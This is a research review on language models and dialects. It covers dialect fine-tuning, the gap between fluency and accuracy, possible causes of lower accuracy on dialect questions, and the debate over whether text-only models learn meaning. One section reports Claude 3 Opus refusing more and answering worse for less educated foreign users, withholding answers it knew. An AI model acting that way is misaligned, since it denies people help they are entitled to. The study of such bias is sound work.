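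For each variety, two native or near-native speakers compared answers from one of the fine-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, with answers from its ordinary version. Leaving out ties, they judged the fine-tuned model's answers more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English, where they saw no clear difference.

Painter and colleagues then tried three ways of training the models further. Two of them rewarded text in which a classifier detected more dialect features from a list of 135, and gave a smaller reward for preserving the meaning. One method, GRPO, produced the highest density of these features. But when the human raters chose the most dialectal of three answers, one from each method, GRPO's answer was not the most frequent choice for any of the varieties.

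The features came from a catalogue of grammar found in different varieties of English, which records that a feature exists but not when a fluent speaker would use it. One model trained on Northern British English, when asked for the best advice it had ever received, wrote that the advice had helped "us" to "make decisions that align with me core values", which puts a dialect pronoun into the language of a self-help book. Painter and colleagues also mark "youself" as a dialect feature in an Australian answer, although it looks like a typo.

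Painter and colleagues cite earlier work to say that current models understand these dialects but answer in standard American English. They do not test this themselves. In their own experiments, the models used almost no dialect features before the dialect fine-tuning, but the questions were in standard English, so the models had little reason to use any.

A test of understanding would not have shown most of these changes. In classifying Indian English text as positive or negative, for example, Qwen3 8B scored between 89.6% and 90.0% after the dialect fine-tuning, whichever further training it received. The raters judged only how dialectal the answers were, so the study does not show whether the answers were correct or fluent.

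Researchers also disagree about how much dialect a model should use. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should be able to choose a reply in their own variety. *MDial* (2026) argues that models should not copy most of a user's dialect grammar. If a user prefers a reply in standard English, testers should judge its fluency as standard English and not mark it down for lacking dialect features.

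### Who judged whether the text was fluent?

Only some of the studies had people rate fluency, and two relied mainly on a language model.

| Study | Main judge of the language | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues | human scorers, using criteria written by Saudi experts | errors of language and content, with no separate fluency score |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Kimi K3 | fluency in the requested language |
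| Al Kautsar and colleagues | GPT-5, compared with human ratings in four dialects | fluency and dialect, scored separately |
| Robinson and colleagues | human annotators | fluency, with separate ratings of how dialectal the text was |
| Painter and colleagues | two native or near-native speakers per variety | how dialectal the text was |

A model's ratings of dialect can differ from those of native speakers. In a study by Al Kautsar and colleagues, GPT-5 rated its own dialect translations 4.70 for fluency and native speakers' translations 4.00. GPT-5 may write unusually polished dialect, but it may also prefer its own style or a more formal one.

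Humans and GPT-5 both rated translations into Emirati by Qwen3-8B, another small model. Their ratings differed by an average of 3.40 points out of a possible 4 for fluency, but only 0.92 for preserving the meaning. One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B often wrote standard Arabic when asked for dialect, which a rater could call fluent if judging it as Arabic but a failure if judging it as Emirati.

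### Can one score stand in for the other?

The output in the Saudi study was often fluent but wrong, while the output in Upper Sorbian was mostly right but clumsy. Together, these results suggest a double dissociation, in which either ability can change while the other holds steady. However, the results come from different tasks, and the Saudi study did not measure fluency separately.

In Kochelka and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma 4 E2B was more faithful but less fluent than Tiny Aya, another small model, on the same records and with the same judge. Averaged over all four languages, Gemma 4 E2B scored 4.12 for faithfulness and 2.84 for fluency, while Tiny Aya scored 3.66 and 3.74. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranked them the same way on both measures. The larger Gemma 4 31B was about as fluent as Tiny Aya, at 3.76, but scored 4.94 for faithfulness.

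Training can also make a model less accurate while barely changing its fluency, so checking only the language can miss most of the damage. Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to translate dialect into standard Arabic. Its score for preserving the meaning fell from 3.42 to 2.12, while its fluency score only fell from 3.20 to 3.12. Its score for writing in the right variety rose from 3.42 to 3.82.

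A fluency score therefore can't replace an accuracy score, or the reverse. The two are still related, since the larger models in Kochelka and colleagues' study generally did better on both. A double dissociation in scores also doesn't show that a model learns form and meaning separately. The Upper Sorbian sentences were more faithful than fluent, but the models were given the content and had to supply the form themselves, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the idea that models learn form more readily than meaning.

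## What causes the fall in accuracy?

No study has isolated a single cause. The best-supported explanation is that models handle unfamiliar grammar less reliably. Damaged questions could also account for part of the fall, and a model may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. These explanations predict different results, so experiments can in principle separate them.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
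|---|---|---|
| The rewriting changed the meaning | Dialect speakers miss the rewritten questions too | Accuracy still falls on pairs that dialect speakers treat as equivalent |
| The tokenizer splits dialect words badly | The gap closes when the splitting changes | The gap stays |
| The wording is unfamiliar | Accuracy falls further as the text gets more surprising | Other text that is just as surprising does little harm |
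| A few grammar rules cause the trouble | Changing one rule reproduces most of the fall | Many rules each contribute a little |
| The model treats the speaker differently | Accuracy falls when only the description of the speaker changes | The description makes no difference |

In August 2026, Yang published the broadest attempt to trace the cause. She examined tokenizers, training signals, reward models and the models' answers, using pairs of texts in standard English and a dialect.

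### Did the rewriting change the meaning?

Yang first checked that the paired texts meant the same thing. She used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1. Sentences that software had rewritten into five dialects had a similarity above 0.98 to their originals, and tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) had a similarity of 0.92 to standard versions written by people. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

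These scores rule out a change of subject, but not the small changes that can ruin a question. "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" and "Robert has twice as many cars as Joe" would probably score close to 1. The scores also depend on more than meaning. Random or alternating capital letters lowered the similarity of the tweets to between 0.70 and 0.79, although the words stayed the same. Replacing 5% of the characters at random, which can destroy a name or a number, left the similarity at 0.956, higher than for AAVE. Yang ran this check on the sentences and tweets, not on the ReDial problems she used to measure accuracy.

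If only three questions in a hundred were ruined, accuracy would fall by about three points, roughly the gap Yang found. A direct test would be to give both versions of each question to AAVE speakers and compare their scores.

### Does the tokenizer cause the fall?

Seven tokenizers split the AAVE tweets into an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard versions, or about seven extra tokens in a 100-word text.

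However, dialects that need more tokens do not always show a larger fall in accuracy. Yang found that Appalachian English and AAVE needed more tokens than standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. Pan and colleagues, who used the same rewriting software, found the largest overall falls in accuracy for Singaporean and Indian English.

Yang also tested this more directly by feeding nine small models the ReDial problems one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" were both split into single characters. If the usual way of splitting words caused the fall in accuracy, the gap between standard English and AAVE should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

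This makes it unlikely that splitting the question itself causes most of the fall. But the tokenizer could still have done harm during training. These models learned from text that the usual tokenizer had split, and a model trained on "buildin'" only in fragments may have learned less about it. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, which Yang did not do ("We conduct no model training").

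She also trained a simple classifier to identify a question's dialect from a model's internal activity. It was right more than 99% of the time with the usual tokens and at least 86% with single characters. Yang counts this as evidence that the dialect gap extends into the model's internal workings. But telling two dialects apart is not a fault, since a person who understands both perfectly can do it, and a model needs to do it to reply in the user's dialect.

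### Is the wording simply unfamiliar?

If a dialect is rare in the training text, a model should predict it poorly. Yang found higher loss on AAVE in all nine base models she tested, with gaps of 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e to the power of the loss. A higher perplexity means the model predicted the text less well.

Pan and colleagues found that the dialects with the most surprising text also tended to have the largest falls in accuracy. On a set of science questions called SciQ, average perplexity rose from 47 to 94 in Chicano English and to 1,196 in Singaporean English. Across all the questions in their three tests, accuracy fell least in Chicano English and most in Singaporean English. This fits the idea that unfamiliar wording causes the fall. However, the software also made far more changes to produce Singaporean English, so the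 ranking would be the same if those changes had damaged the questions. Accuracy on SciQ also fell by only 1.6 to 2.6 points in Singaporean English, even though perplexity was about 25 times as high.

Yang's comparison with random noise is harder to explain by unfamiliarity alone. She deleted 15% of the characters from the standard ReDial problems, which typically made their perplexity 2.06 times as high. Rewriting the problems in AAVE typically made it 1.65 times as high. If surprise caused the errors, deleting characters should have lowered accuracy more than AAVE did. Instead, AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the various kinds of noise and translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

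One explanation is that the models don't know AAVE grammar, and that the strangeness of the text matters less. Missing letters leave the grammar intact, so a reader can restore the original sentence word by word, whereas "He done ask the school" requires knowing what "done" means in AAVE. But the same pattern would appear if rewriting had damaged some of the questions. A human rewriter occasionally turns a problem into one with a different answer, which random noise rarely does.

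The small losses for translation also need checking. Yang's languages included Yoruba and Khmer, in which small models usually do much worse than in English. Some of the models may have scored so low in standard English that they had little accuracy to lose.

More training has not closed the gap. Yang converted the ReDial problems to multiple choice and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5. When the models wrote out their working, all eight lost between 1.5 and 5.7 points, with GPT-5.5 falling from 91.1% to 88.0%. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. Llama lost 5.7 points with 8 billion parameters and only 4.4 with 70 billion, but the larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one, 4.4 points compared with 1.5.

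Having the models write out their working did not reliably help either, although it had helped GPT-4o in Lin and colleagues' original study. It narrowed the gap in four of the eight models and widened it in the other four. Yang had also cleaned up the problems, using GPT-5 mini to correct the grammar in one set. If this improved the standard versions more than the AAVE ones, it would have widened the gap.

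### What do the gradients show?

Yang compared a model's gradients on the same problem in each dialect. A gradient is the list of small adjustments to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on a text. She reasoned that the same problem should call for similar adjustments in either dialect. To make the comparison manageable, she compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

| Texts compared | Average gradient similarity |
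|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems, both in standard English | 0.57 |
| A standard problem and the same text with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| A standard problem and the same text with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| A standard problem and its AAVE version | 0.35 |
| A standard problem and the same text in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Two versions of one problem therefore produced less similar gradients than two different problems in standard English. Yang concludes that familiar content in a dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated content in standard English.

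The way the loss is calculated suggests a simpler explanation. A model computes a score for every possible token before it produces probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient's magnitude is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.90, or ninety times as large, when p is 0.10. The most surprising tokens therefore tend to dominate the gradient. In an AAVE text, many of these are presumably dialect spellings and small grammatical words that the standard version lacks.

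The result for capital letters supports this reading. Alternating capitals don't change the meaning, but they lowered the similarity more than AAVE did, so the measure is mostly tracking form.

The gradient may still reflect meaning. Yang compared matched problems in different varieties of English with unrelated problems in the same variety, so both content and variety changed between the two comparisons. To isolate the effect of content, Yang would have to compare a standard problem with an unrelated problem in AAVE. If that similarity were, say, 0.25, the 0.35 for matched pairs would show that shared meaning makes the gradients more similar. The experiment shows that form outweighs meaning in the training signal on these texts, but not that models learn only form.

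Gradient similarity also measures only the direction of the adjustments that texts require, and two texts can require different adjustments but be equally easy to learn from. Yang took her gradients from models that had already finished pretraining, so the gradients do not show how form and meaning developed during pretraining.

There is little sign that the mismatch causes wrong answers. If diverging gradients led to errors, average similarity should have been lower when a model got at least one version wrong. It was 0.354 in those cases and 0.348 when the model answered both correctly. Yang uses the same figures to rule out hard problems as the reason for the mismatch.

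### Do a few grammar rules cause most of the fall?

Pan and colleagues looked for the cause in particular features of grammar. Their software can apply one rule at a time, so they could measure how much each rule lowers accuracy. They report reductions of up to 20% and conclude that three rules explain most of the loss in several dialects. For each rule, the table gives an example that Pan and colleagues chose because it changed GPT-4o-mini's answer from right to wrong.

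| Rule | Rewritten question | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "it" in place of "there" | "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" | no; yes |
| no form of "to be" before a noun phrase | "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?" | 5 over 10; 4 over 10 |
| "y'all" in place of "you" | a request for the critical value for a 94% confidence interval, starting "Y'all gotta" | 1.88; 1.96 |

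The last example is especially odd because "Y'all gotta" has no bearing on the statistics. The wrong answer, 1.96, is the value for a 95% interval, which is much more common in textbooks. The model had all the information it needed but gave the more familiar number. But a single changed answer could be chance.

Both headline findings need qualifying. The 20% figure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Over all the rewritten questions, the largest fall was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on yes/no questions in Singaporean English. The paper's tables list a fall of 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on exam questions in Chicano English, but this compares its accuracy on the rewritten questions with its accuracy on the whole test in standard English. GPT-4o-mini had answered only 66.5% of those questions correctly in standard English, compared with 71.5% of the whole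 test, so the rewriting itself lowered its accuracy by about 1.1 points.

The claim about three rules has a similar limit. Each rule alone reproduced at least 45% of the loss, and 64% to 85% in the American dialects, but only on questions where the rule could be used and the model had been right in standard English. "It" for "there" could be used in about 5% of the questions, "y'all" in 4%, and the missing "to be" in 18%.

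By a rough calculation, the three rules together account for about a quarter of the fall in accuracy for African American English, if their effects simply add up. On the questions they could apply to, they lowered accuracy by 3.11, 1.26 and 0.96 points respectively. Multiplying each fall by that rule's share of the questions and adding the results gives about 0.4 points. The total fall, averaged over all questions and models, was about 1.4 points.

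The rest seems to be spread over many rules. Pan and colleagues grouped the rules into 13 categories and found that 12 of them significantly lowered the chance of a correct answer. The category that includes both "it" for "there" and the missing "to be" had only the fifth-largest effect. Changes to tense, pronouns and relative clauses had larger effects.

Using several rules at once can also lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On 4,452 questions where three common features of Singaporean English could all be applied, the separate losses added up to 1.21 points, but applying all three together lowered accuracy by 2.00 points. A model may handle one unfamiliar structure but fail when several occur in the same sentence.

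### Single-word changes in Egyptian Arabic

Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) applied this one-feature method to two dialects of Egyptian Arabic in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*. Cairene, spoken in the capital, is more prestigious than Sa'idi, spoken in southern Egypt. Changing one small word is less likely to damage a question than rewriting all of it. The study also has a control that Pan and colleagues lacked, in which a nonsense word replaces the dialect word.

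The researchers first measured the probability that five models gave to three versions of each sentence: the original from a Sa'idi text, a version with one feature changed to its Cairene equivalent, and a nonsense version. Four of the models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. In about 90% of those cases, the Sa'idi version was still more probable than the nonsense version. The models had evidently learned something about Sa'idi, but less than about Cairene.

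Accuracy on exam questions often followed the same order. The table shows results for Jais-2, a model built for Arabic and English, on questions in standard Arabic.

| Words changed | Cairene | Sa'idi | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 65.4% | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Two or more features | 64.5% | 61.2% | 55.9% |

We would expect this pattern if unfamiliar wording causes errors, and altered meaning is unlikely to explain the difference between the two dialects. But the pattern did not always hold. On one test, the Egyptian model NileChat scored 41.4% whether the questions used Sa'idi or nonsense words. Llama 3.1 did significantly worse on Sa'idi in only two conditions, and in both the difference disappeared when the questions contained more Sa'idi features.

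The results also depend heavily on two words. In about 72% of the standard Arabic questions with a single change, the Sa'idi version shortens the preposition "in" or "on" to a single letter. The models may have treated some of these changes as typing errors.

Eida and colleagues also show why it is misleading to look only at questions that a model first got right. Of the standard Arabic exam questions that NileChat answered correctly with a Cairene word, it got 29.6% wrong with the Sa'idi word. Of those it answered correctly with the Sa'idi word, it got 27.9% wrong with the Cairene one. The first figure alone would suggest a severe bias against Sa'idi, but the model's overall scores differed by only 0.6 points. Because its answers changed often in both directions, the results are strong evidence of surface reliance but only weak evidence that Sa'idi speakers get worse answers.

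### Do models treat the speaker differently?

In all the explanations so far, the model has trouble with the question. It could also understand the question but give a worse answer because of what the wording suggests about the person asking.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, MIT researchers Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested a version of this idea on models from 2023 and 2024. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and left the question's standard English wording unchanged.

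Some of the biographies were in non-standard English. One fictional Texan "didn't get much schoolin'", so his biography conveyed both his education and his dialect. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the language and hobbies in each pair of biographies nearly the same and varied only the education. The table gives accuracy on science questions.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
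|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself probably lowered its accuracy. Only Claude's results clearly suggest that a model responded to the user's education.

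The MIT team counted refusals as incorrect answers, which explains part of Claude's fall in accuracy. Across their experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* (2026) quotes Kabbara as saying that "the model clearly knows the correct answer and provides it to other users". The accuracy gap can therefore arise even when the model understands the wording.

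It is less clear why Claude did this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters may have taught models to withhold answers that a user might misunderstand, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that Claude was continuing the biography in the character's voice, including the gaps in the character's knowledge. It seems to have done this in some replies. When asked how to beat inflation, for example, it answered as a villager who did not worry about such complicated money matters. A model that did the same with a question in dialect might imitate a stereotype of the speaker.

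The February 2026 news report describes models that are now several generations old. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and found that users' self-descriptions could still affect whether a factual answer was correct. Some of the descriptions were irrelevant to the question. For example, a user described as an aspiring shipbroker asked where a German scientist studied medicine. If a model gets this wrong, the irrelevant detail is a more likely cause than a low estimate of the user's ability.

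Neither study tested questions in dialect, so they show that models can treat speakers differently, not that this explains the fall. The results for GPT-4 suggest that it isn't the main cause in every model. In the MIT experiments on education and country, biographies lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 3 points at most. In Zhou and colleagues' study, AAVE lowered its accuracy in the humanities by 11.7 points, though the questions and perhaps the model version were different. A better test would put a greeting in AAVE before a question in standard English. If accuracy fell, trouble with the question's grammar could not be the reason.

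Yang looked for a bias against AAVE in reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning. She had ten of them score the same correct answer to the standard English and AAVE versions of each problem. Eight gave the two versions significantly different scores on average, but not always in the same direction. Together, the ten favoured standard English on coding problems and AAVE on logic and scheduling problems. When Yang scored words in isolation, those found only in the AAVE texts received higher scores than those found only in the standard English texts.

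These results do not show a consistent penalty that fine-tuning could pass on to a chatbot. Even a consistent penalty might have little effect, because fine-tuning typically compares several answers to the same question. If a reward model took one point off every answer to an AAVE question, the differences between those answers would stay the same.

### Why does the generated text look just as confident?

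Yang found that the entropy of the generated text barely changed when accuracy fell on AAVE questions, which is the closest she comes to addressing the gap between fluency and accuracy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, and 0.69 nats if the model splits its probability evenly between two.

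Entropy measures a model's confidence, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. In the fishing problem from ReDial, the shortest time is 80 minutes, but a solver who overlooks that the two purchases can happen at once gets 85. Suppose a model gives "80" a probability of 0.95 and "85" a probability of 0.05 when the problem is in standard English, and the reverse when it is in AAVE. The entropy is 0.20 nats both times, although the model's preferred answer is right only in standard English.

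An average over the whole text can also hide a change in entropy at the answer. If the answer is one token out of 100 and its entropy rises by one nat, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. Yang reports a difference in entropy between the standard and AAVE versions at the step where the model gives its answer. So the models' confidence in their answers may have differed between the two versions, even though the average looked the same.

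Entropy also doesn't measure fluency as speakers judge it. Stiff, repetitive prose can have lower entropy than a lively idiom because it is easier to predict. Much of the text in this experiment was step-by-step working for maths, coding and scheduling problems, which has little style to judge.

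## Can a model trained only on text learn meaning?

The best-known argument for the surface-only claim is in *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, and meaning as a connection between form and something outside language. They write this connection as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to get across. A listener understands "Open the window!" by working out from the words what the speaker wants done to a real window.

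Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn how expressions connect to what people intend to communicate, because text contains only the expressions. They say the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context, because people must be able to check that meaning against the world.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

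Small talk goes well, because any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks B how building it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned similar things, so the octopus sends that. If that satisfies A, it is only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

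Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning from any amount of text. They accept that it can learn an incomplete "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar.

Bender and Koller use the story to claim that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and that its replies will eventually reveal this. The second claim has held up less well. When they sent a message about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. But they were also trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever telegraph, so the octopus may fail because it lacks information about bears, not because it has only text. A person who has read about bears but never seen one could probably help A too.

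The argument also covers only models trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on extra information, such as labels marking whether one sentence follows from another. The argument therefore applies to pretraining and does not by itself show what a fine-tuned chatbot understands.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper takes this view from the earlier argument and does not test it experimentally.

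### Does meaning require contact with the world?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts, and is not determined by reference. For example, nobody has seen or touched a prime number, but we know what "prime" means because we know how it relates to "number", "divide" and "one". Text is full of such relations. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings, because we can't tell from its training data.

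One difficulty is that conceptual role can explain a lot of meaning without explaining reference, because the same relations between words can fit more than one set of things. Suppose somebody swapped "left" and "right" in every book. The books would still be consistent, and a reader who knew the words only from books wouldn't notice. That reader would know that left is the opposite of right and that most people write with one particular hand, but not which hand to raise when asked for the right one.

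Another reply is that a model can inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this view to Mandelkern and Linzen (2024). People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name. It is debatable whether a model belongs to that community in the relevant sense, since a parrot that says "Andromeda" presumably refers to nothing. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

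Part of the dispute is over the definition of "meaning". If meaning is a link to something outside language, it is hard to see how a model could learn it from text alone. If meaning also includes what a sentence implies and the situation it describes, the question is open, and researchers can test it.

### What can text reveal in principle?

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied part of the dispute mathematically. They asked whether a learner could work out which expressions mean the same thing without having to know what they refer to. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. These questions stand in for clues in ordinary text. For example, a programmer who writes "x = 3; assert x == 3" reveals that "x" and "3" have the same value at that point.

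The learner succeeds if each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To label "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the order as the label. "4+4" gets the same label. The labels show that the two expressions are equal, but don't connect either one to actual quantities, such as eight apples.

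A model trained only on text can fail to learn meaning if an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages, each with its own hidden number M. A program in one of these languages checks whether a number n is less than M, and the learner must decide when the check gives the same result as "True". Suppose the check has come out true for every n up to 1,000,000. The check could always be true because M is infinite, or it could fail on the next number because M is 1,000,001. No finite set of questions can rule out every such possibility.

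This result requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the numbers get. A person given only the same answers would also fail. If n has an upper limit, the task becomes easy because each question can halve the remaining range, so a learner can find M among a million possibilities with about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural language, although they expect it to be harder. The positive result doesn't carry over directly either, because a learner can't ask questions of ordinary text and get answers on demand.

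In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) take a different approach and ask how well anyone could recover a speaker's intent from the words alone. Their analysis starts from this equation, in which M is now the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once we know the words. It equals the uncertainty that remains even in context, plus the uncertainty that context removes. For example, Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so the words of a question may leave "you" and "he" equally likely. The uncertainty is then 0.69 nats, and context removes all of it if the situation makes clear who is meant. But a model that is given only the words can't pick the right pronoun more than 50% of the time on such questions, however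 it was trained.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 subtitles from Chinese television, about a fifth of which lacked the pronoun. They calculated that nobody could identify more than about 93% of the pronouns from the subtitles alone. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I", got 85% right. They then trained classifiers on the internal states of six models, three of which had also learned from images, and the classifiers did little better than the rule.

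A person who read one subtitle without seeing the programme would face the same ceiling. A chatbot can usually draw on the earlier conversation, which counts as context under Cheng and Cotterell's definition. A model that fails to recover a missing "you" may still have learned what "you" means. The result shows a limit on what a reader can get from an isolated sentence, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from a large body of text.

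### Can a probe find meaning inside a model?

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for meaning inside a small model. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Programs have an exact meaning because each command has a defined effect on the robot's situation.

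Researchers trained a language model to predict the next token on 500,000 random programs. Each program followed five pairs of grids, written as text, that showed a robot's world before and after the program ran. The text never showed the steps in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given new pairs of grids.

To find out whether the model kept track of the steps, Jin and Rinard used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained their probes to predict, after each command the model wrote, the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The most powerful of the three probes scored 82.3%, averaged over the three facts.

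A high score does not prove that the model tracks the robot. The hidden states might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to work out the robot's position from it. One standard check, which Jin and Rinard attribute to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train a probe on random labels. For instance, researchers might randomly label "table" a verb and "run" an adjective. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model.

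Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant rather than using random labels, which would also have destroyed the orderly way commands combine. They kept the model's hidden states and programs the same, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules, and trained a new probe to predict that. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probe should have done about as well as the original.

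| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes did worse under the new rules. The larger falls, in the last column, may overstate the model's contribution, because changing all five commands makes the robot's direction harder to work out even from a perfect list of commands. Four of the commands then turn the robot, compared with two under the real rules. Swapping left and right is a fairer test because it only mirrors the robot's path. Scores then fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but the falls tended to grow as the model got better at writing programs. Most of a probe's score could still come from the probe itself, but probably not all of it.

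Jin and Rinard also report, on weaker evidence, that the model represents what it is about to write. The best probe scored 77.3% at predicting the robot's situation two commands ahead, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, lower than the 83.9% from assuming no change.

Bender and Koller describe a thought experiment in which a model reads all the Java code on the website GitHub but sees no examples of what the programs do. Jin and Rinard's model, by contrast, saw such examples before every program. Without them, it could hardly have learned which command turns left, since the programs were random. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from examples like these, but only if its developers had built in the ability to interpret them, which Jin and Rinard did not do.

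### In what order did the model learn?

Jin and Rinard divide the model's training into three phases:

| Phase | Part of training | What the model wrote | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | first 50% | repetitive programs | about 10% |
| Syntax | 50% to 75% | increasingly varied programs | 10% to 25% |
| Semantics | 75% to the end | equally varied but more accurate programs | 25% to over 90% |

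At one point in the babbling phase, the model answered every problem with the same nine commands to pick up a marker. The probes scored well then only because they had so little to learn, and they scored equally well with left and right swapped. Their scores reached a low in the syntax phase, then rose along with the share of correct programs.

This seems to support the claim that models learn form before meaning, although the model had little syntax to learn in the middle phase. The software let it write only valid commands, and this version of Karel has almost no grammar, since the commands can come in any order. The model was learning to write varied programs that resembled its training data, which is quite different from learning how English verbs agree with their subjects.

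### What happens when researchers change the board?

Probes can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Experiments with the board game Othello address this. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without showing it the board. A probe could still recover the position of the discs from the model's hidden states.

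The researchers then edited the model's hidden states to represent a different board position. The model's next moves tended to fit the edited board, even though the list of moves in its input hadn't changed. Patterns in that list alone would not explain this result.

Li and colleagues made the edit in several layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) reports that editing a single layer also had an effect, but editing several worked better. According to the paper, this is because the model builds up its picture of the board over many layers and uses it along the way.

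At first, linear probes worked less well than more complex ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues (2023) found the reason. The model labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the label for the same disc changes every turn. With these labels, a linear probe could recover the board, and a simple edit could change the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similar results in a model with only four layers, half as many as the original.

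### Is the surface-only claim still tenable?

The claim that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning does not hold for language models in general. Othello-GPT was trained only on written lists of moves, but it represents the state of the board, which the lists never show, and uses it to predict the next move.

Bender and Koller's supporters could reply that a board position is not a communicative intent, and that the model represents only how the squares relate to one another. If somebody rotated the board and renamed the squares to match, the lists of moves would stay the same, so they contain no information about which physical corner is which. This defends their claim about reference, but a model that keeps track of a board is doing more than reproducing patterns of words.

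It is much less clear how much meaning models learn from ordinary text. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, and in Jin and Rinard's data, every program does exactly what the grids show, but human writing leaves things out and is sometimes false. A model predicting the next word in a novel has far less evidence about the situation, and could often do well by relying on common phrases. The models in these experiments also each learned a single tiny world from a huge number of examples, far more than any language model gets for most of the situations people write about.

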